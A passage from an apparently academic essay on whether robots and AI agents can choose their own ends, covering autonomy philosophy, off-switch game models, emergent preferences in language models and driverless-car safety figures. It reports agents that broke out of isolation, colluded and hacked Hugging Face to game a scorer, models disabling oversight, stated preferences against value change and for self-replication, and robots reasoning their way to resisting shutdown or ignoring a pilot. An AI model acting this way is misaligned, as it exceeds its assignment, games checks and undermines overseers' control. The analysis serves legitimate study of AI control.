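The computer scientist Louise Dennis replied to Totschnig in the same year. She also rejects the finality argument, but on the more practical ground that no real machine reasons as well as the argument requires. A perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality, so any machine works with an imperfect one. It might choose an action that it expected to leave its goal intact and find, too late, that the action had changed the goal. For example, the insulin drone might install an update to improve its route-finding and end up giving deliveries a different priority.

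A change of this kind is an accident, and it no more makes the drone self-governing than a blow to the head makes a person self-governing. Dennis also describes how a machine could change its goal deliberately. A machine with little time may choose an action that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. A machine may also choose a safe action over a risky one with a higher expected payoff, or follow a logical rule that overrides the payoff. Because such a machine does not always maximise its expected payoff, it might sometimes choose to rewrite its goal even though its own model did not rate that choice highest.

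Some branches of AI don't build systems to maximise a quantity. In planning systems, a goal is usually a state of affairs that the machine either has or has not brought about, so a planner with the goal of making enough paper clips can finish the job. Such a system needs no final goal, but Dennis notes that there is no widely agreed way for it to add new goals to the list it selects from, so it does not have full autonomy in Totschnig's sense either.

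Dennis disagrees with Totschnig about whether a machine that never changes its final goal can be fully autonomous. She imagines a machine whose fixed final goal is to promote the good of humanity. It makes paper clips only because it judges that people need them, and when there are enough, it makes something else. Totschnig would probably deny that this machine is fully autonomous. Dennis thinks that many people would call it fully autonomous, since it adopts and drops projects much as they do, and she sees no clear reason not to call it that while philosophers still disagree about what autonomy is.

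The practical test for autonomy of ends is whether someone can replace the machine's goal without convincing it of anything. Someone could stop Dennis's machine from making paper clips by convincing it that people had enough. But if an engineer could also change its final goal by editing a file, it would have autonomy of ends over its projects but not over that goal.

### What would make the ends its own

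A robot could change its goals often without any of them being its own in the way a person's goals are. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä (2016) argue that it matters how an agent came by its goals. They grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers could one day build robots with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their values, but even these robots might not be autonomous.

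Their argument uses a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth is equally talented but, after years of careful thought, values many other things more. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, on reflection, approves of her life just as fully. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are now alike in every relevant respect.

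Unlike Beth, who had values of her own before she was brainwashed, a robot has none before its engineers start work. Mele extends his account to this case by imagining a devil who creates an agent with certain values already in place. If the agent cannot shed those values, they are compelled, even if it identifies with them. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in this position. Learning does not free them, because a robot needs some objective before it has any motivation to learn, and its makers have to program that objective.

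One could object that people do not choose their genes or upbringing either. Hakli and Mäkelä answer with the story of a boy whose tyrannical father raises him to be a soldier. He becomes a mercenary, but grows uneasy about the killing, gives up nearly all his old values and ends up a peace activist. His upbringing shaped him, but he was able to reject the values it gave him. They doubt whether anyone can imagine the same story about a robot.

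This answer relies mostly on the ability to shed a value. If Totschnig is right, a sufficiently general machine could shed the goal its makers gave it, and its origin in a laboratory would matter much less. If he is wrong, people may also have values they cannot shed, such as the wish to avoid agony. Hakli and Mäkelä say a value can be compelled even if no agent imposed it, so evolution could have compelled some of ours. That makes it harder for them to distinguish robots from people in the way they want.

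The cognitive scientist Willem Haselager proposed in 2005 that a system's goals are its own because of its body and its continuing effort to keep that body stable. A lost walker looks for food and shelter because her body will fail without them. The insulin drone returns to its charger when its battery runs low only because it cannot deliver insulin without power. It would destroy itself if that got more insulin to the huts.

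Haselager's proposal explains why hunger seems to be the walker's own in a way that the delivery is not the drone's. It explains less well why a rescuer's decision to risk her life for a stranger is her own, since that goal threatens her body. His condition may describe how an agent first comes to have ends of its own without limiting which ends it can later develop. The proposal also poses a problem for anyone who wants useful robots, because a robot whose goals all grew from keeping itself intact would have a reason to resist being switched off. Such a robot would also lack the feature on which Arkin bases his main argument for armed robots, which is that they have no need to protect themselves.

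In the handbook chapter *Autonomy*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler (2020) asks what a machine would need before its self-generated goals could threaten humanity. He starts from three features of autonomy that the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden identified. First, the agent's own experience must have shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour. Second, those mechanisms should arise within the agent instead of following an outside design, roughly as a flock stays together when each bird keeps near its neighbours without colliding. Third, the agent must be able to reflect on the mechanisms and change them. Each feature comes in degrees, so a machine can be more autonomous in one respect than in another.

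Wheeler thinks that a fully autonomous agent would also have to form its own plan of life and revise it in light of experience. This raises hard questions about what makes a plan the agent's own and whether planning a life requires consciousness. He sees a possible way forward in neuroscience, where some researchers suggest that the brain takes on new values by Bayesian inference, a method of adjusting the probability of a hypothesis as evidence comes in. Engineers have long used the same method in AI.

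The method works well for beliefs. If the drone sees fresh footprints, it can raise its estimate of the chance that a walker is nearby. It is less clear what would count as evidence that walkers matter more than glaciers. To update a value this way, the drone would already need a standard for telling better values from worse, and someone would have to supply that standard or explain how the drone could find it.

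### Robots that choose what to learn

Some laboratory robots already pick goals that nobody listed for them. *Acceptable Misalignment* (Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) places open-ended learning at the highest level of robot autonomy, above choosing means and intermediate tasks. An open-ended learner is meant to acquire knowledge and skills for as long as it operates.

Many open-ended learners have what researchers call intrinsic motivation. The robot generates a reward for itself when it meets something new, makes a surprising discovery or gets better at a skill. A reward for getting better is known as learning progress, and in a simple version it is just the recent change in the robot's success rate:

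progress = success rate now − success rate before

A drone with this reward might compare four activities after a week of practice.

| Activity | Last week | This week | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing on flat ground | 98% | 98% | 0 |
| Landing on a slope | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
| Perching on a cable | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Guessing the direction of random gusts | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The robot would practise landing on slopes, because flat ground is too easy to teach it anything, cables are too hard for now, and random gusts are impossible to learn. Once it had mastered slopes, it would stop improving there and move on. If its new skills had brought cables within reach, it would perhaps try those next, even if no engineer had thought of them.

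Scheunemann, Salge and colleagues (2021), in *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested a different reward on a small rolling robot. It measures how much the robot's past sensor readings reveal about its future ones:

information = uncertainty about the future − uncertainty that remains once the past is known

To score well, the robot has to seek out varied experiences that it can still predict, which tends to produce behavior that looks like play. If it sits still, it scores almost nothing because its future holds no surprises. If it tumbles at random, it also scores badly because its past does not help to predict what comes next. Twenty-four people interacted with this robot and with a version that only reacted to them. They rated the intrinsically motivated one as warmer, a quality that includes seeming friendly and trustworthy.

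Warmth describes how people saw the robot. Scheunemann and colleagues say that motivations which humans install in a robot are "actually extrinsic", and that the technical models only imitate real intrinsic motivation. Van Lier and colleagues likewise describe open-ended learning as an assigned "meta-task of learning as much as possible". The drone chooses slopes over cables, but it did not choose to value progress, and it cannot decide that it has learned enough and would rather do something else. Its learning goals are means to the reward, just as crossing the saddle between two peaks is a means to delivering insulin.

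The comparison is not exact, because engineers who assign a robot a delivery know what they are asking for, while those who assign it to learn specify only the form of its goals, not their content. Such a robot could therefore surprise its makers badly even with no autonomy over its final goal. Van Lier and colleagues point out that industry usually needs far less freedom than this, since companies build robots for particular purposes. They expect the techniques to be useful where the task is vague or the surroundings are unknown.

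### Preferences that developers did not choose

Training might also produce preferences in a machine that nobody assigned, even as a meta-task. Most of the evidence concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which some engineers now also use to plan the actions of robots. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 of these models pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The model had to say which it preferred. The researchers asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, and then tried to fit all the answers with a single scale of value:

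P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is the average value the model places on an outcome, σ² is the variance of the value, and Φ turns the result into a probability. If x's average value is one unit above y's, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. If no set of values fits the answers well, the model has no consistent preferences of this kind.

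The fit improved as models became more capable. The largest models had circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, they named their most valued option more than 60 per cent of the time. Some of the values were ones no developer would have wanted. The answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

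Mazeika and colleagues also asked the models to rank futures in which a model's preferences had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to such changes, especially to reversals of their strongest preferences, as one would expect from the finality argument. But the models were ranking hypothetical futures, and Mazeika and colleagues say the results do not show that present models actively resist changes to their values. They also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. They did not have to convince it of anything, so by the practical test it lacked autonomy of ends.

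Other researchers question how consistent the preferences are. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) varies the statements a model has to evaluate and checks whether its preferences shift steadily in one direction. Models were substantially less coherent than earlier work had suggested, and the paper recommends some scepticism about claims of emergent values. By contrast, Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found near-perfect consistency when models chose between investments. The subject matter may explain part of the difference, since it is easier to tell which of two returns is larger than which of two moral situations is worse. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) traces a wider dispute between researchers who treat a model as having one stable set of values and those who find that its values depend on how it is tested.

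Even consistent preferences may have little effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the ranking exercise with seven models and could predict about 94 per cent of the choices they had held back. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Judges compared the texts without knowing which outcome was at stake in each.

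| What differed between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the first text |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome against a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An appeal for special effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The models could clearly write better when told to, and they wrote worse when success would fund something harmful. But they did not reliably write better when success would bring about an outcome they had ranked highly. If a person ranked saving a species above almost everything but worked no harder when a species was at stake, we would doubt the ranking. The models' response to harmful causes looks more like motivation, although developers probably trained them to avoid those causes.

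Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose. When the tasks differed only in length, such as 10 or 20 items, models tended to pick the shorter one more often for dull work, such as converting temperatures, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. This gap was larger in more capable models. When models could choose between a question whose honest answer would be unwelcome and an otherwise similar question, they picked the first only about one time in seven.

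In another part of the study, the models could write essays about anything. A program labelled 336 of the 400 essays "contemplative". The researchers then wrote questions that called for contemplative writing, and nearly every model preferred these to every type of question that people had actually asked. Wang and colleagues call several of the preferences emergent, because they see no reason for a company to train a model to dislike tedious work that its customers want done.

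That conclusion is plausible but unproven. Models learn from human writing, in which people often complain about dull chores, so they may be imitating our aversion. Finding out would require testing the models as they were before companies trained them to be assistants, and Wang and colleagues had no access to those versions. Several models also strongly favored whichever option came first, or whichever came second, and the researchers had to correct for this. Their results are compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's, because a preference may affect which task a model picks without affecting how hard it works for a distant reward.

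If such preferences ever governed a robot, neither the developers nor the robot would have chosen its ends, which would have come out of training. The robot would resemble the mercenary before his change of heart. The machine Totschnig describes examines its goals and keeps those it finds valid, but none of these experiments tested for that.

### Which ends a robot would choose

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals are independent, so a machine at almost any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. This is easy to accept if intelligence is only skill in finding means, which Kant's physician and poisoner may have equally. General intelligence, as Totschnig understands it, also includes understanding what makes a goal worth having. But a machine that was good only at finding means could still be extremely dangerous, whether or not it counted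 as intelligent.

Totschnig thinks the goals a general AI would choose depend on where values come from, a question philosophers have not settled. He considers four views and argues that, under each of them, we should expect the machine to change its original goal.

On the objectivist view, values are part of the world, and a machine could discover them much as it discovers facts. A more intelligent machine would then probably have better ends, though they might not suit us. If animals mattered much more than most people believe, a machine that discovered this might try to close the slaughterhouses. On the Kantian view, the machine would find its values in its own reason. This view is the most reassuring of the four because Kant's moral law requires respect for all rational beings, and Hooker's claim that a truly autonomous machine would be ethical belongs to the same tradition. The reassurance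 depends on showing that reason does require this respect.

On the evolutionary view, an agent's values come from its evolution. The nearest equivalent for a robot would be design and selection by companies, which keep the versions that sell and discard the rest. A robot might value whatever had helped its predecessors survive, including pleasing customers or getting itself copied. Mazeika and colleagues found that current models have a moderate preference for outcomes in which systems like themselves multiply.

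Totschnig's prediction is least convincing on the subjectivist view, which holds that values come only from the agent's own will. A machine that accepted this view might choose a new goal, but it could equally well decide to keep making paper clips. It would then have reflected on its goal and endorsed it, and people would be no safer than if it had never reflected at all.

The good news, according to Totschnig, is that nobody needs to fear a machine that blindly fills the universe with paper clips. The bad news is that nobody can hope to keep a machine of human intelligence under control by giving it the right goal. The subjectivist case casts doubt on the good news. Dennis questions the bad news, because the machine might not have to find all its values for itself. If people could impose values it couldn't change, it might be free to choose its goals within them and still be friendly. Hakli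 and Mäkelä would call such values compelled, so on their account the machine would be friendly but not autonomous. Dennis's proposal would also require people to state their values accurately.

Van Lier and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this completely. People disagree about who should choose the values and which to include, values change over time, and engineers may be unable to encode all the exceptions. They conclude that some robots will sometimes act against human values whatever their makers do, and that makers should aim to keep the harm rare and small. They compare this to a playground, where children will always fall, but the builders can limit the height of the climbing frame and put soft ground beneath it.

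Wheeler ends his chapter by speculating, more hopefully, that a driverless car or a weapon might do less unintended harm if it could consider how its actions affect beings that can suffer and revise its plans accordingly. Greater autonomy might then make machines safer, provided that empathy shaped their plans. He admits that this is a very large condition. Also, a playground's owners can dig up the ground and start again after an accident, but the owners of a robot with its own ends might have to persuade it to let them rebuild it.

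## Can the choice of means be kept apart from the choice of ends?

A robot that chose only means would not need to be persuaded to accept a new goal. Bryson recommends building only such robots, and armies want such weapons too. The recommendation assumes that a machine can choose means without deciding what matters, but even ordinary route planning casts some doubt on that.

### How many minutes an injury is worth

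Suppose a passenger tells a driverless taxi to take her to the station, and the car knows two routes. Route A takes 20 minutes and carries a 1 in a million risk of injuring someone. Route B goes past a school and takes 15 minutes, with a risk of 3 in a million. These risks are invented, though engineers could estimate real ones from crash records. To compare the routes, the software has to put minutes and injuries on one scale:

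cost = minutes + λ × injury risk

Here λ is the number of minutes of travel that the software treats as equal to one injury. The car takes the route with the lower cost.

| λ (minutes per injury) | Cost of route A | Cost of route B | Car takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 15 | B |
| 1 million | 21 | 18 | B |
| 2.5 million | 22.5 | 22.5 | Either |
| 4 million | 24 | 27 | A |

The car switches routes when λ is 2.5 million minutes, or a little under five years. On a single trip the choice hardly matters. But a fleet that makes a million such trips by route B instead of route A saves its passengers 5 million minutes and, on average, injures two more people. Whoever sets λ decides whether the time saved is worth the injuries. The passenger chose to go to the station, but she probably doesn't know that someone else made this decision for her.

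Engineers who leave injuries out of the formula are still making the decision, because they set λ to zero. An enormous λ would make the car take a very slow road whenever it was even slightly safer. Engineers could also train the software on human drivers to learn λ from their habits, but it would copy a trade-off that the drivers may never have thought about.

Someone who wants to keep means and ends apart can reply that "go to the station" was only part of the goal. The passenger also wants to arrive unhurt, without the taxi hitting a child on the way. On this view, the company supplied part of the final goal when it set λ, and the car still chose only the means. This seems right, but it makes autonomy of means harder to grant safely. People have to specify every trade-off the machine may face, and the machine will settle any they leave out when it chooses its means. Arkin's ethical governor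 needed the same kind of number, since someone had to decide how many civilian deaths to allow for a target of a given importance.

### Who should set the weight

Neither the passenger nor the company is impartial about λ. Both gain when the taxi is quick, while a cyclist on route B bears some of the risk and saves no time.

In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), Leben offers a contract-based way to be impartial by applying Rawls's veil of ignorance to collisions in which the car must endanger someone. The car estimates each person's chance of survival under each possible action, then follows the maximin rule, which selects the action that gives the worst-off person the best chance. Suppose that swerving gives the passenger a 70 per cent chance of survival and a pedestrian 95 per cent, while braking in lane gives them 99 and 40 per cent. The lowest chance is 70 per cent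 if the car swerves and 40 per cent if it brakes, so it swerves. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben argues that engineers should judge such algorithms by how well they solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested beings, and should not simply imitate human moral psychology.

The rule compares chances of survival and does not include time, so it does not produce a value for λ. If engineers applied it to routes as it stands, no number of minutes saved could justify extra danger to the person most at risk. But they could extend the contract to include time. Someone who did not know whether she would be the passenger or the cyclist would probably accept a little risk for quicker journeys, since she might be the passenger. She would also insist that an injury to a cyclist count as much as an injury to a passenger. On this extension, λ should be the figure that people would accept without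 knowing which of the two they would be.

Keeling (2018) rejects the collision rule in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. One objection is that maximin ignores how many people are in danger. Suppose one action gives one person a 10 per cent chance of survival and ten others 99 per cent each, while another gives all eleven 11 per cent. Maximin selects the second because its lowest chance of survival is 11 per cent rather than 10. On average, the first action would lead to about one death and the second to almost ten. A self-interested person with an equal chance of being any of the eleven would surely choose the first. The contract may therefore be a good way to think about λ even if maximin is the wrong rule to draw from it.

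A second problem with any imagined contract is that real passengers and cyclists disagree about risk, and none of them has agreed to its terms. A legislature or road safety regulator could at least hear from both groups and publish the figure it chose.

### Subgoals that work like ends

A machine can also acquire something close to an end while only choosing means. The rescue drone's goal of clearing the saddle was harmless because the drone dropped it when the pilot cancelled the delivery. Other subgoals are useful for so many purposes that a machine may never drop them.

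Staying switched on is the standard example. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot sent to fetch coffee could resist being switched off without fearing death, because it only has to work out that it can't deliver the coffee while it is off.

Suppose the rescue service's planner counts only completed deliveries. The pilot cancels 50 of every 1,000 flights, usually because the walker turns out to have insulin after all. Each cancellation lowers the planner's score, so the drone would score 1,000 instead of 950 if it flew with its radio receiver off. A sufficiently capable planner might discover this. Its final goal would still be the one people gave it, but the drone would act as if it also had the goal of avoiding the pilot's messages.

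In principle, one could still distinguish this subgoal from an end by giving the drone a task it could do better with the receiver on. If it then turned the receiver on, it never valued silence for its own sake. The test is less useful for staying switched on, because that helps with almost every task people would assign. They might never see the robot give up staying on, and they would need the same precautions as if it valued its own survival.

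### Software agents that broke into another company

Software has already pursued a subgoal far outside its assignment. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves) on computer security problems. Some of these agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let outside researchers examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. The researchers published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

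OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these took part in the attack. Because of an error in the test, many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to trick the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and they acknowledged in their reasoning that this was outside their assignment. The scorer did not actually make the check they were trying to evade.

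These agents were not robots, and their assigned task was to exploit weaknesses in software, so breaking into a computer was much closer to their work than it would be to a nursing robot's. The incident does not show how often a robot would do anything comparable. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never appeared on the message board.

It does show that a machine can do serious harm with autonomy of means alone. No one needed to give the agents a harmful goal, and the attack makes sense as a step towards passing a test. Setting only the end does not limit the means, and a machine that can recognise an action as out of bounds may still take it.

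Some of the behaviour is harder to describe as a choice of means. Agents volunteered for experiments that could wreck their own chances, to get information for the others. This made no sense if an agent's only goal was to pass its own test. Helping the group to cheat might have been a subgoal that outlasted the goal it served. But the agents that recruited volunteers sought out those with little budget left, and told some that they had no score to lose, so the sacrifice may often have been small. METR also found a general inclination to help peers, which training might have produced. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so its findings are not enough to determine whether the agents had acquired anything like an end of their own.

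### Machines that are unsure what people want

Russell thinks the underlying mistake is to give a machine a fixed objective that it treats as certain. He proposes that machines aim to satisfy people's preferences while being uncertain what those preferences are. Such a machine would have a reason to ask before acting and to let people switch it off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, turns this idea into a simple model. A robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once and bypass its owner, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the owner either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the owner, but it is uncertain whether she would like the action.

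Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a box of old papers. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the owner wants the space, which would make throwing them out worth +10 to her, and a 40 per cent chance that the papers are her late father's letters, which would make it worth −10.

| Robot's choice | She wants the space (60%) | She wants the letters (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
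| Throw the papers out | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Propose it and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because an owner who knows what is in the box will stop the robot exactly when stopping it helps. The robot gains 4 by waiting, which is the expected harm it avoids.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if the human always decides correctly, the robot never does worse by waiting, and does strictly better if it is uncertain whether the action would turn out well or badly. The result depends on the robot treating the off switch as information. If the switch went off at random, as in a power cut, the robot would learn nothing about the letters by waiting and would do better to act.

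In this design, people still supply the robot's final goal, which is to satisfy their preferences. But the robot has to infer those preferences, so it has some latitude over which ends it serves from day to day, as Totschnig's machine does when it reinterprets an order. Its willingness to be corrected is supposed to make up for this latitude.

### When deferring stops paying

Suppose the owner can make mistakes, and gives the right answer with probability *c*, whichever answer is right. Waiting is then worth 10*c* − 4. At 90 per cent accuracy that is 5, which is still better than acting at once. At 50 per cent it is only 1, and the robot should throw the papers out without asking. Waiting and acting at once are worth the same when she is right 60 per cent of the time, which is how often the robot would be right if it acted without asking. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot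 should therefore defer only to someone more reliable than its own best guess.

The incentive therefore weakens as the robot learns. Once it is 95 per cent sure that she wants the space, it has reason to defer to her only if she is right more than 95 per cent of the time. If it is completely certain, any chance of human error gives it a reason to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same tension between the robot's uncertainty and human error using a subtler model, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. Sometimes the robot is right not to defer; for example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not let him switch it off.

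*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that, when the human reasons imperfectly, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. But a robot designed to be permanently unsure will underestimate what it knows and keep asking about things it could have done without asking. The resulting loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Asking can also be harmful in itself. In the example, the robot should ask only if the owner loses less than 4 from the interruption. A weapon that has under half a second to stop a missile has no time to ask.

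The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. The human knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of an operating system. The assistant knows only which version the code suits. All four combinations of computer and code are equally likely, and refusing to run the code is worth 0.

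| | Code suits the old version | Code suits the new version |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs the old version** | +3 | −5 |
| **Computer runs the new version** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best to refuse on the old version and agree on the new one, for an average of 1. If the assistant instead runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best arrangement for both therefore has the assistant bypass the human half the time, even though she reasons perfectly and they want the same thing.

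The problem disappears if the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, because she can then make every decision herself. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving her more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount, can sometimes make the assistant defer less. This matters for robots because they may have sensors and computing speed that no supervisor can match.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions two further assumptions. The robot might not value learning, in which case the chance to hear the owner's answer would give it no reason to wait. Or it might value learning but not be certain to learn what she actually prefers. If the owner says "fine" while reading her phone, for instance, the robot may have learned only that she was busy.

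A more basic criticism is that people sometimes want bad things. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, welcome Russell's move away from fixed objectives but think he should have gone further. They want machines to reason about which ends are good as well as which ends people have. Such a robot would still be uncertain, but about what there is good reason to do. They do not ask for autonomy in Kant's sense, which machines may never be capable of.

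Their criticism is fair, since a perfectly deferential robot would help a cruel owner as readily as a kind one. But their remedy gives up part of what made Russell's proposal attractive. A robot that defers to its owner to learn what she prefers will accept her answer, but one that is trying to find out what is good may treat her answer as one opinion among several and carry on.

### Ceding control

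If autonomy of means can lead to such trouble, one response is to grant less of it. Four researchers at Hugging Face made this case in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh et al., 2025), the year before the attack on their company. They argue that the more control people cede to an AI agent, the greater the risk to people. They distinguish five levels of autonomy by what the AI model controls in the program around it.

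| Level | What the model controls |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs |
| Router | Which of the developers' paths the program follows |
| Tool call | Which of the developers' functions to run, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and whether to continue |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs itself |

Mitchell and colleagues consider 14 values, including privacy, safety and accuracy, at each of these levels. Some problems, such as a language model's tendency to state falsehoods, exist at the lowest level and grow worse higher up as each error feeds into the next step. Security changes most at the top level. At the first four levels, developers control what code the agent can use and can block dangerous connections, but an agent that writes its own code may open connections they did not foresee. Actions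 that are safe one at a time can also combine into something harmful.

Their most vivid example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning systems and found the error. The case supports keeping a human check when there is time to use it and the human has other evidence to consult.

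The argument rests on a review of products and research, not on measured rates of harm, so it gives reasons to expect more risk but doesn't estimate how much. Mitchell and colleagues also say that agents can help more as they need less guidance, but they find no clear benefit in the highest level of autonomy. That conclusion is easier to accept under the definition in their introduction, where "fully autonomous" means running code beyond any limits people have set. Many programming assistants write and run new code inside a restricted environment, and they are much less alarming as long as the restrictions hold.

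A fully autonomous agent in this sense may have no ends of its own. The sample program that illustrates the top level begins with a user's request. Mitchell and colleagues are therefore mostly concerned with unsupervised operation and with how freely a machine may choose its means.

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the question of ends with a three-level scale. A system at the first level pursues objectives that others set, one at the second adapts to changes in its surroundings, and one at the third develops its own objectives. The paper calls an AI system fully autonomous if it is at the third level and also lacks responsible human oversight. In the terms used so far, such a system has autonomy of ends and operates unsupervised.

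Most of their 12 arguments, however, would apply equally to a machine that never chose a goal, including those about biased decisions, job losses, attacks by hackers and people's blind trust in what a machine tells them. They say that even autonomous weapons at the second level would threaten humanity if nobody oversaw them. As evidence that AI systems change their goals, they cite experiments in which models tried to disable oversight after researchers had strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. Disabling oversight looks more like a subgoal than a new end, because the models were trying to remove an obstacle to a goal that someone had given them.

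Adewumi and colleagues also reject Hooker's claim that a truly autonomous machine would be ethical, arguing that people are autonomous and often behave badly. Hooker would deny that the bad behaviour was autonomous, but overseers would still have to deal with it.

They propose oversight as the remedy and leave developers to decide what form it should take in each field. Under their definition, a machine that set its own objectives under responsible oversight would not be fully autonomous, so they do not oppose such machines as such. Someone like Bryson, who objects to robots with ends of their own even in a locked laboratory, needs different arguments.

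### Autonomy as a design choice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It argues that developers can set this separately from what the agent is able to do, so machines won't necessarily need less supervision as they become more capable. The paper describes five roles for the user. The rescue service could give its pilot any of these roles without changing the drone's motors, sensors or planning software.

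| Pilot's role | How the drone would work |
|---|---|
| Operator | The pilot plans the flight, and the drone helps when she asks |
| Collaborator | They share the planning, and she can take over at any time |
| Consultant | The drone plans and flies, and asks her advice along the way |
| Approver | The drone asks only when it is stuck or about to do something serious |
| Observer | The drone never asks, and she can only watch or press an emergency switch |

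A simple program that does calculations all day with nobody watching can therefore have much more autonomy than a capable drone. If Feng and colleagues are right, a company can't excuse an unsupervised robot by saying that its technology had become that good.

Feng and colleagues concede that capability can influence autonomy, and the July 2026 attack shows one way this can happen. OpenAI had designed its agents to work in isolation, but they were able to get around the design. How well a design choice like isolation works depends on what the agents can do. Supervision can also weaken without any change to the machine. Feng and colleagues warn that a bored approver may begin to approve everything, which would in effect make her an observer.

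They propose that an independent body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, and that developers renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or surroundings change. To find the level, testers would first let the agent work alone and then add human help until it succeeded. This procedure partly undoes the separation between autonomy and capability. A clumsy drone designed never to consult anyone would receive a low autonomy rating because it would keep failing until someone helped it, even though it might be especially unsafe to leave unsupervised.

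Even close supervision of a machine doesn't settle who sets its values. A taxi passenger who approves every route is approving the one ranked first using the company's λ. If the designers showed her both routes with their times and risks and let her choose, she would have more control over the trade-off, but the cyclist on route B would still have no say in it.

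## What the record of driverless cars, surgical robots and autonomous weapons shows

The cyclist on route B may care less about who set λ than about whether the taxi is more likely than a human driver to hit her. Several arguments for unsupervised robots depend on such comparisons. Arkin expects robots to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, and Formosa and Ryan expect driverless cars to be safer than human drivers. Driverless taxis have now covered enough miles to test the claim about cars. The evidence on surgery comes mainly from laboratory work on pig organs, and armies publish very little about their weapons' error rates.

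### Driverless taxis and injuries

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

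| Crashes causing | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag to open in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The counts in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's percentages and its figures for crashes avoided. Three serious crashes is so few that the same fleet might have had one or seven by chance. An exact 95 per cent Poisson interval, the usual way to allow for chance in such counts, runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. Even the top of that range is 85 per cent below the human figure. The same method gives a reduction of between 79 and 85 per cent for injuries of any kind.

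The taxis do much better in some situations than in others. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers, a reduction of only 48 per cent. These include crashes in which another driver runs into the back of a taxi, which the taxi can do little to prevent.

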